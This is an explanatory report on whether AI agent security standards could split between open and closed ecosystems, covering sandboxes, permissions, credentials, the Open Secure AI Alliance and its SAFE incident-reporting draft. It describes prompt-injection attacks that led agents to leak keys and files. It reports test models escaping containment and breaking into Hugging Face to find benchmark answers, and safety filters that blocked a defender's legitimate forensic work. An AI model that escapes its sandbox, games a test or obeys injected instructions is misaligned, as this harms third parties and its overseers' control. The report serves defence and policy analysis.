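# Could AI agent security standards split between open and closed ecosystems?

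## What do agent security standards cover, and what would it mean for them to fragment?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools, such as an email account, a command line or a payment service. Agent security standards are the shared rules, formats and software that limit where an agent may run, what it may do and whose authority it may use. Companies, government agencies and industry coalitions were writing such standards in 2026. One coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, formed around open models and tools and launched without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed out. Those three companies develop many of the most capable models, so agents could end up under two sets of rules, one from the makers of open systems and one from the makers of closed ones.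 How much a split would matter depends on which kinds of rules differ and what those rules do.

### An agent that reads email, edits code and pays refunds

Suppose a small online shop runs an agent with access to its support inbox, its code repository and its payment service. A customer writes that the checkout charged her twice. The agent reads the email, finds and fixes the bug in the code, and asks the payment service to refund the second charge.

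The model itself only takes in text and produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model answers with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This may repeat hundreds of times before the task ends. The shop's refund therefore starts as text that names the payment tool and an amount, and money moves only when other software acts on that text.

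That other software is the harness, the code around the model that gives it context, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and repositories in which the agent acts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, but also treats the harness as separate from the model. The harness can greatly affect performance. According to *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026), OpenAI raised one model's score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing how the harness retained and condensed earlier work. Most security rules also apply at the harness, because the agent's requests to act pass through it.

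The text of the customer's email enters the same prompt as the shop's own instructions. OpenAI's interface marks parts of the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight they should carry, but the model has only learned to apply those weights, and nothing guarantees that it will. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that exploits this to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's example, an attacker writes an email telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The shop's agent could also encounter such text in a repository file or in the notes on a payment record.

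Training makes models more resistant to attack, but some attacks still succeed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The second figure is probably the better guide for an inbox that anyone can write to. Security rules therefore also have to limit what happens after a model follows the wrong instruction.

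A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes an agent can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) calls for a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access and no credentials except those someone explicitly grants. If the shop's sandbox contains only the code repository, an injected instruction to copy the payroll folder fails because the agent cannot reach that folder. The sandbox does not protect the repository itself, which the agent must be able to edit, or prevent a fraudulent refund, because the agent needs access to the payment service to do its job.

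Permissioning covers that gap with rules that set which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval and which the harness blocks. The shop might let its agent read email freely, require a person's approval for any refund above $50 and block changes to customers' bank details. Approval works as long as the person pays attention. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so that rate alone does not prove carelessness, but the company also observed that people looked less closely as the requests piled up. Adding a sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, because the agent could work inside the boundary without asking. Software can also replace the human approver, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that attackers can adapt to a second model that screens the first one's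 output, and that fixed rules must be specified very exactly in advance.

Credential handling is how an agent obtains, holds, uses and loses the keys and tokens that prove its authority. The usual failure is what *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls ambient authority, where credentials are left accessible in the environment the agent runs in. Anthropic tested this danger on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step told Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect.

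Keeping the keys away from the agent would have stopped the attack whatever the model did. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the user's credentials stay in the computer's key store. The agent's code runs in an isolated machine, which gets only a limited token that expires when the session ends. The shop could similarly give its agent a token valid only for refunds to the original card. An email with injected instructions could still trigger a wrong refund, but it could not empty the account.

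### What people mean by a standard

People in this field use the word "standard" for at least five different things, and two rival versions coexist much more easily in some of these cases than in others.

A **protocol specification** fixes the format of the messages that two programs exchange. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created for connecting agents to tools and later gave to a Linux Foundation body. If the payment service supported only MCP and the shop's harness only a rival protocol, no refund could go through until someone wrote an adapter. Two protocols can coexist, but tool makers must then support both or choose one, and each adapter adds code between the agent and the payment service. Anthropic argues that with an open protocol, designers can build security properties in once instead of patching them into each deployment.

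A **list of required controls** sets out what an organisation must have in place, such as activity logs or limits on an agent's privileges. The US standards agency NIST is preparing several such lists, called control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as fully specified sets of controls and guidance, tailored from a general baseline. NIST plans overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but by late October 2026 its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered only an outline for predictive AI. (The title follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with Google and Anthropic staff among its chairs, says it is writing its own checklist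 and scorecard.

Official guidance is similar to these lists but looser. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, tells organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong and to consider whether a simpler solution would carry less risk.

Two lists of controls can coexist with little harm if one company can satisfy both. If one list requires logs and the other requires approval for large payments, for example, a company can do both, and its main loss is the time it spends on two assessments. Serious harm arises only if one list forbids what the other requires, or if buyers accept either list and suppliers choose the easier one.

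**Reference software** is working code that others can run or copy. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for instance, places each agent in a sandbox and enforces permissions outside the model, according to Digital Watch's *NVIDIA introduces infrastructure-level security model for autonomous AI agents*. Rival versions usually do little damage. The shop picks one, the payment service works the same either way, and a flaw in one product does not expose the users of the other. Still, a few heavily tested sandboxes are probably better than dozens that few people have attacked. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products held up well, while the network filter it had written itself failed.

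An **incident-reporting practice** determines how organisations tell one another what went wrong. The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes how SAFE would collect incidents and near misses in confidence and turn recurring failures into shared controls. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* presents the proposal as a draft open for comment.

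Duplication does the most direct damage in reporting, because a report is valuable when it reaches everyone with the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that existing channels for AI flaws gather different information, sort harms into incompatible categories and follow different rules on sharing. Reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't make it any faster to report it to the next. If an injected email tricked the shop's agent into paying a thief, another shop with the same harness might never hear of it. Two reporting schemes can coexist safely only if they exchange records in a form both can use.

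A **public commitment** is a company's published promise about its own conduct. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), for example, is built on principles such as human control and privacy. Any number of these commitments can coexist because no software depends on their wording, but customers cannot easily tell which are worth more. Anthropic acknowledges that companies use their own methods to test their agents' resistance to prompt injection and that nobody independently verifies the results.

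### Open and closed are properties of each layer

A model's weights are the numerical parameters it acquires in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download and run on their own machines. Anyone can also inspect and modify such models, according to an industry letter supporting them that Microsoft (2026) published. Users can reach a closed model only through services its developer controls or licenses.

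Open-source AI is a stricter category than open-weight AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, objects that releasing only the weights leaves out the training code and training data. Its definition of open-source AI, explained in *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition*, requires the software used to prepare the data and train the model, the resulting parameters, and all the data that the developer can legally share. Someone with only the weights can run and probe a model but cannot retrace how a fault got into it. The Linux Foundation supports open weights but acknowledges in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that no single developer controls weights after their release and that modified versions can be hard to trace.

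Companies do not divide neatly into an open camp and a closed camp, because a single company can make some layers of an agent open and keep others closed. OpenAI's best models are closed, but it publishes the Codex harness as open source, while "model access and managed services remain separate", in the words of Bonamy and Choi. (Liu lists Codex as closed, which is true of the models it normally uses but not of the harness.) Users can also point the harness at any service that accepts the same request format, as Bolin explains, so it could run an open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Code harness is not open source, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s secret weapon underneath Codex*, but Anthropic has published the code of the sandbox inside it. Anthropic, whose main models are closed, also created MCP, the protocol that many open and closed agents use to reach their tools.

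Open-weight models can also share features with closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but at 1.56 terabytes, few customers could run it themselves. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already selling access through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The licence requires larger sellers to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the company calls the model open-weight, never open source.

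A customer may not know an open-weight model is involved. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, built its own model on top of the earlier Kimi K2.5 and did not disclose this until Moonshot's staff worked it out, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). If the shop bought its agent from such a supplier, a security standard written for open models would apply to one layer of a product that otherwise looks closed.

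### Incompatible and weaker are different harms

Standards fragment when separate groups write separate rules for the same job. The rules could then be incompatible, so that a system built to one set needs extra conversion before it can work with systems built to the other or be assessed under it. They could also be weaker than a feasible common rule, leaving agents easier to subvert or their failures more harmful.

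Instruction files are incompatible across coding agents, but no format is less secure than another. Most coding agents read a file of standing instructions from the project they work on, and Liu records a different convention for almost every product, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex, and .clinerules for the open-source agent Cline. If the shop writes "never change the refund code without a test" in one of these files and then switches agents, the new agent may not load the rule until someone copies it across. This is a nuisance, and forgetting to copy the rule could cause an accident, but converting the files takes only an afternoon.

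A security weakness is harder to notice when it doesn't cause incompatibility, because everything still works. Bolin noted in January 2026 that Codex's sandbox covered only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and that tools connected through MCP had to provide their own protection. The shop's payment tool would connect without trouble and run outside the sandbox. A stricter rule may not be practical, though. Anthropic tried running local MCP tools inside Claude Cowork's isolated machine, then moved them out, partly because they were harder to audit there and broke when the machine updated.

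The same product offers a clearer case, because a better rule was available. Claude Cowork let the agent contact only approved internet addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's own key to that service. In the demonstration, Claude read the user's other files and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic then required traffic to its service to carry the session's own token as well, which blocked the attacker's key. If every vendor had adopted the original rule, their products would have been compatible but open to the same kind of theft.

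## Why did an open alliance form without the largest labs, and what has it proposed?

The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July 2026, less than three weeks after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with an open-weight model because closed ones had blocked the work, and the alliance made this its main argument for open defences. Its members have since put forward a collection of security tools and one draft set of rules, an incident-reporting scheme called SAFE. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still not on the membership list in late October.

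### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own. According to OpenAI (2026), its staff had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release, on a benchmark of hacking ability. They had left off the filters that normally block risky cyber work because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the benchmark's answers.

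The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to a Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini, the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result, so they do not seem to have been trying to cause damage.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. The company first sent this material to commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator pasting in real attack commands from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

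Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Analysis agents built on GLM reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would usually have expected. The log, which referred to stolen credentials, never left the company's systems.

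This is good evidence that a defender should have a capable model under its own control. It is weaker evidence for openness in general, because Hugging Face benefited from having a model that would do the work and keep the data in-house. Hugging Face does not mention anyone inspecting or modifying GLM's weights. A closed model with looser filters for verified defenders could also have done the analysis, although the log would then have gone to an outside provider. OpenAI runs such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. That helps Hugging Face with the next incident, but a company that has not enrolled before an attack would presumably face the same filters.

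Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and vet it before they need it, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### A letter, then an alliance

While Hugging Face was investigating, a political dispute over open-weight models was growing in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration was considering responses, including sanctions on Chinese labs it accused of improper distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one).

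On 24 July, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter against restricting open weights. They argue that open weights spread access to AI, strengthen competition and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that the risks are "real and distinct", but reply that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparably capable models. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to fund shared datasets, evaluation tools and computing power. The letter contains no technical rules for agents, so signing it commits a company to a position on US policy but doesn't require it to change its products.

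Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Amazon also signed. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

NVIDIA launched the alliance the following Monday. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* attributes the launch directly to the Hugging Face incident, while The Stack links it to the release of Kimi K3. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* gives some support to both explanations. It uses Hugging Face as its main example and ends with a request that policymakers treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", so the alliance was a policy campaign as well as a technical project from the start.

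### Who joined, and why the labs may have stayed out

Press counts of the founding members range from "over 30" in Tom's Hardware to "nearly 40" in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. On 4 August, eight days after the launch, NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* put membership at more than 120. NVIDIA also kept adding names to its original announcement, which by late October listed about 120 organisations and called all of them "inaugural partners". The list includes Amazon, which joined on 4 August, so the label does not reliably identify the founding members.

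The members include cloud companies such as Microsoft, security firms such as CrowdStrike and Okta, and large users of software such as Visa and Capital One. Several develop models themselves, including Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not on the October list, but neither is Meta, although it signed the letter. Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face used, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, are also missing, even though the alliance speaks for open models and theirs are among the best known. It is therefore not very accurate to describe the alliance as open companies against closed ones.

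None of the three big American labs seems to have explained its absence in public. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the reason was not clear. The Stack reports that NVIDIA failed to persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to join, and attributes "the decision not to join" to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's concerns about weaponised open models. But Amodei's statement, which Anthropic published on the day of the launch, is about the letter and a possible ban on Chinese models, and does not mention the alliance.

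The statement explains why Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. But he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions.

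Some observers preferred a commercial explanation. The Next Web quotes the investor Bill Gurley as saying that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Axios argued more generally that NVIDIA gains from every additional model that runs on its chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which were preparing to go public, earn their money from access to models that only they control. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal.

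Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have stayed out of the alliance for practical reasons. It came together quickly, and the labs already had other places to work on security, such as CoSAI. Commercial interest fits Anthropic's absence from the letter, but OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, and they signed it. Because they signed, opposition to open weights doesn't easily explain why they stayed out of the alliance three days later. On 25 June, a month before the alliance launched, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort to repair flaws in open-source software. All three labs took part alongside NVIDIA, so they were willing to do security work with that company under the foundation that now hosts the alliance.

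### The case for defences that users can inspect and run

The alliance argues that a company under attack should be able to run its AI tools itself, so that it can decide what they may do and keep its data in-house. If it can only rent them, it depends on the seller's filters and has to send the seller its logs. NVIDIA adds that relying on a few closed providers gives an economy single points of failure, while open tools let many organisations defend themselves independently.

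NVIDIA also argues that open tools become safer because more people can test and repair them. That argument applies to more than the model. The Linux Foundation, which joined at the launch, points out that in recent evaluations, systems of several smaller models have often beaten larger frontier models because of how the harness connected them. If the harness shapes an agent's behaviour that much, outsiders need to be able to examine it too. The Open Secure AI Alliance divides an agent into seven layers, from the model down to the hardware that protects its keys, and wants the parts around the model to be as open to testing as the model itself. It also wants defences that keep working when a customer changes models or suppliers.

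NVIDIA says in its announcement that "the world needs both closed and open models." It accepts that people can strip the safeguards from open models, but argues that closed systems can also be misused and that the remedy is to combine openness with safeguards, evaluation, rules against malicious use and fast repairs.

The main disagreement with Anthropic is over whether wide access to capable models favours defence, and the July incident does not resolve it. The intruding models were closed, which supports NVIDIA's point that keeping weights secret does not guarantee safety. But they were running without their usual filters, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards permanently. Hugging Face's quick investigation shows that open weights can help a defender, but one case cannot show whether they help defenders more than attackers. Amodei's biological example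 does not settle the question for cybersecurity either, because a company can often patch software in days, while no one can protect a population from a new virus that fast.

This dispute is about who should have powerful models, and it has little to do with how to build a sandbox, when to require human approval or how long a token should last. A company could agree with Amodei about open weights and still use every tool the alliance has published.

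The alliance has mostly produced tools so far. NVIDIA has contributed a research harness, NOOA, and the sandboxing software OpenShell, while HPE works on SPIFFE, a way for programs to prove their identity. Red Hat founded a project called asago, which turns an organisation's own rules, such as those it derives from NIST guidance or the EU's AI Act, into limits on what its agents may do. Microsoft's RAMPART converts past incidents into tests that run again whenever the software changes. Uber released parts of a system that reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt through the tool calls to the outcome, and runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

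In its announcements, NVIDIA lists these projects without asking members to adopt one another's. Some do the same job. For example, at least five members, including Capital One, Cloudflare and Visa, offer their own tools for finding flaws in code. The projects are reference software, so a company can use one and ignore the rest. A mandatory common specification would be more likely to conflict with the labs' practices, but the alliance had not published one by the time it moved to the Linux Foundation.

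### The critics, and what the Linux Foundation could fix

Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table". He also asked for agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope. If the online shop's agent refunded thousands of dollars to a thief, the shop, the model's developer, the maker of the harness and the payment service could all blame one another, and better tools would not settle which of them should pay. An industry group could draft model contract terms, but courts and legislatures would still have to decide the cases contracts do not cover.

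Gene Moody, field chief technology officer at the software company Action1, doubted that the alliance could have much effect on models that people run themselves. He argued that once a model is on someone's own machine, a skilled person can modify, remove or replace its safety controls like any other software. This is a strong objection to relying on the model's good behaviour, and no alliance rule will bind a criminal with a downloaded model. It is a weaker objection to the tools that the alliance mostly offers, which help careful users protect themselves. A shop that installs a sandbox to protect itself from its own agent, for example, has no reason to remove it.

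John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, said many of the new AI security initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments regulated, and that it remained to be seen whether the initiatives would be enough. The alliance's appeal to policymakers fits that description, although an industry standard introduced before a law can still be useful.

Control was another worry, because one company, NVIDIA, had founded the alliance and also sells the chips on which many open models run. Its launch announcement named no charter, board or procedure for adopting a standard, so a competitor had no obvious way to know who would decide whether its contribution became part of the shared defences.

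The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* describes the foundation as taking over from NVIDIA and offering a neutral home for the work. The foundation had already promised in July to provide a place for competitors to work on shared infrastructure, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*. The move addresses the objection that NVIDIA owned the project, but does less to settle how the alliance will make decisions. At the time of the move, the alliance's home page invited newcomers to contribute tools, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for regulators, but did not explain who would vote on a standard or how a member could object to one.

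Even under neutral governance and without any special vote, NVIDIA could keep a good deal of influence because other members' products depend on its software. Okta is building its examples of agent identity for agents that run inside NVIDIA's OpenShell, Cisco's governance software runs on top of OpenShell, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of NVIDIA's models for cyber defence. Open code reduces this risk, since members could copy OpenShell and develop it separately if they disliked the direction NVIDIA took.

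The move did not address Moody's objection or liability, and the missing labs had still not joined by late October. It may have made joining easier for them, because a lab can more comfortably join a Linux Foundation project than one run by a major supplier.

### What the SAFE draft would require

The SAFE guidelines are the closest thing the alliance has to a rulebook. Its working group published the draft on 4 August, one week after the alliance formed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and anyone could comment on the draft through GitHub, a code-sharing site.

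The drafters' model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential, voluntary reports of flight safety problems so that the whole industry can learn from them. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano compared the harness to a flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. Investigators who can read the recorder after an accident are more likely to find the control that failed.

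A member would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation,
- breached confidential information, or
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. The drafters wrote that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and an agent's belief that its surroundings were simulated would not remove the duty to report. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would clearly have been reportable, even though the models were only looking for test answers.

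The draft sets different deadlines for different audiences. The July incident gives a rough idea of how demanding they are. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18–19 July. If the deadlines had run from Saturday 18 July, the four-business-day deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the 30-day deadline on 17 August and the 90-day deadline on 16 October.

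| Step in the SAFE draft | Deadline | What happened in the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | OpenAI was working with Hugging Face by 21 July and was still notifying the owners of other accounts on 28 July |
| Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | Hugging Face was still checking on 16 July whether customers' data was affected |
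| Send a confidential first report to SAFE | Four business days | SAFE did not yet exist |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days | OpenAI published preliminary findings on 21 July |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | OpenAI published its findings and planned security changes on 26 August |

OpenAI would have met both of the later SAFE deadlines with weeks to spare, so they would not have sped up its public reports. The longer delay was between the start of the attack on 9 July and OpenAI's staff noticing the signs about nine days later. SAFE would not have shortened that delay, because its deadlines run from discovery. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that the duty to publish within 30 days is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which would give a reluctant company several grounds for delay.

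The rules on evidence could have made more difference. Forlini contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page technical report with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its own account a day later. Outsiders learned only then which third-party product the models had exploited to reach the internet. Under SAFE, a member would preserve the prompts, the agent's recorded steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. The member would also keep system settings, model and safeguard versions, any human approvals and a complete timeline. With these records from each incident, an analyst could check whether the same control had failed at several companies. A leak would be dangerous, however, because the records could contain working credentials and customers' private messages.

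The analysis would cover the whole system, including the monitoring, the people involved and outside suppliers, and including whether a cloud, data or testing partner had undermined a control that everyone assumed was in place. SAFE would then publish what it had learned as tests, detection rules, recommended settings and machine-readable policies. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking all network traffic by default, listing the permitted targets, checking the isolation independently and stopping the agent automatically when its permitted scope is unclear.

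Closed labs already use some of these controls, such as the list of approved addresses in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, so the draft's controls would probably not force open and closed systems into different designs. Anthropic later repaired this address filter, and SAFE would share lessons from repairs like that with every maker of a similar filter.

The Linux Foundation says SAFE should operate independently, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. Model developers, companies that use agents, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part, and government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers". SAFE would not assign blame or enforce anything, and members would still have to follow existing laws and contracts.

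The drafters intend the process to apply equally to open and proprietary systems, and the definition of an incident depends on what the system did, not on how its developer released the model. But the developer of a closed model can see how customers use it and can investigate when something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so only the operator could report an incident. Even if both followed the rules, closed labs might file many more reports than open-weight developers, and readers could mistake this for proof that closed models are more dangerous.

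### Whether SAFE can learn from labs that stay outside

In early September, the alliance's website still listed SAFE as its current request for comments, and the alliance does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Cybersecurity Dive questioned from the start how much support the scheme would get without OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from both companies had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, so the two companies would have had some of the most useful incidents to report.

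Some of the evidence would reach SAFE anyway. Its members include Hugging Face, which helped write the draft, and JFrog, which makes the third-party product that OpenAI's models exploited. Many other members use closed models and could report what those models did, as far as their contracts allow. For ordinary failures, such as an agent that follows instructions injected into an email and misuses a token, the company running the agent probably has most of the relevant records, so SAFE could do useful work on these failures without the labs' help.

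Incidents inside a lab are harder for outsiders to investigate. Hugging Face's logs showed what the agents had done on its systems, but on 16 July the company could not tell which model was responsible. It had no access to OpenAI's prompts, the settings of the test environment or any alerts OpenAI's staff received. In Boitano's comparison, OpenAI had the flight recorder. Victims' reports can help other companies detect a similar intruder, but they don't explain why a lab's containment failed, which is the lesson most likely to prevent another escape.

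The labs can publish that information themselves, and OpenAI has done some of this. It brought in CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the incident, and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. CrowdStrike also helped draft SAFE, so the lab and the alliance already share some expertise. But a lab that publishes its own report decides what to include and when to release it. Labs may also use different categories in their reports, which makes it harder to spot a failure they share.

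OpenAI or Anthropic might be able to take part in SAFE without joining the alliance. The Linux Foundation invited AI developers of every kind to shape the proposal, and the draft lists model developers among SAFE's intended members. The bigger obstacle could be legal, because SAFE offers no safe harbour, meaning no formal protection for companies that voluntarily report damaging facts. Julien Soriano, a deputy head of information security at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of security firms, which are used to trading information about threats. A lab whose model broke into another company has much more to lose, because its report would describe its own failure and could help someone sue it.

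SAFE could also become one more place to send reports. Researchers who find flaws in AI systems often do not know where to report them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and they usually have to work out who else needs to know. A shared report format and an agreement to forward urgent findings would remove much of that work, and the labs could accept both without joining the alliance or changing their position on open weights.

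## Where do the frontier labs set security norms, and how far do memberships overlap?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic work on agent security through three industry bodies, and also make commitments and publish guidelines outside them. Many members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, belong to the same bodies or have signed the same documents, so the companies do not fall into two separate camps. But most of the documents they have signed together contain no technical rules for agents. Shared membership is therefore weak evidence that two companies would build a sandbox or issue a token in the same way.

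### Three bodies with different kinds of authority

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) launched in July 2024 under OASIS, a nonprofit standards body. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) lists fourteen founding members: Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz. CoSAI started with three workstreams, none specifically about agents. It now has a fourth, on secure design patterns for agents, which covers threat models, general designs and the effects of agents on infrastructure.

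CoSAI's technical committee has also published principles for agents, which CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025) summarises under three headings. Agents should be "Human-governed and Accountable", with limits on their authority that match the organisation's tolerance for risk. They should be "Bounded and Resilient", which includes having only the access their purpose requires. They should also be "Transparent and Verifiable", with real-time monitoring and records of all system activity. The online shop's approval rule and refund-only token would do much to meet these principles, but the shop would also have to log what its agent does.

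A frontier lab or an alliance member seems very unlikely to reject any of these principles. They don't specify the details on which two products might conflict, such as who issues the token, how long it lasts and how the payment service checks it. They also allow weak products, because a vendor could call a fairly leaky sandbox "bounded".

CoSAI's guidance is voluntary. It could gain force through OASIS, since formal standards bodies ratify many OASIS standards and governments refer to them when buying software. CoSAI would first have to turn its principles into requirements that a buyer could test.

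Companies pay to sponsor CoSAI, but any developer can take part in its technical work for free. In July 2025, the top tier of sponsors included Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Even so, Anthropic's Akila Srinivasan now co-chairs the technical committee with J.R. Rao of IBM. David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco co-chair the governing board. Cisco also helped lead the drafting of SAFE, the alliance's incident-reporting scheme, so it has a senior role in both groups.

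The Agentic AI Foundation has a more practical authority. The Linux Foundation created it in December 2025 as a neutral home for projects including Anthropic's MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, the format for the instruction files that Codex reads, and the payments company Block contributed an open-source agent called goose. The foundation's top-tier founding members were Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

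MCP is voluntary too, but ignoring it has an immediate consequence, because a company's agents then cannot reach tools that accept only MCP. The foundation's governing board decides on budgets and new projects, while each project's maintainers control its technical direction. A member company can therefore pay for a seat on the board and still be overruled on how MCP should handle tokens.

The Frontier Model Forum is the most exclusive of the three, because only companies that develop frontier models can join. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. OpenAI uses it to exchange information about best practices and threats with other AI providers, according to SC Media. If OpenAI engineers discovered how a model got out of a test environment, they could warn Anthropic and Google through the forum, but Hugging Face, which suffered the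 July break-in, is not a member.

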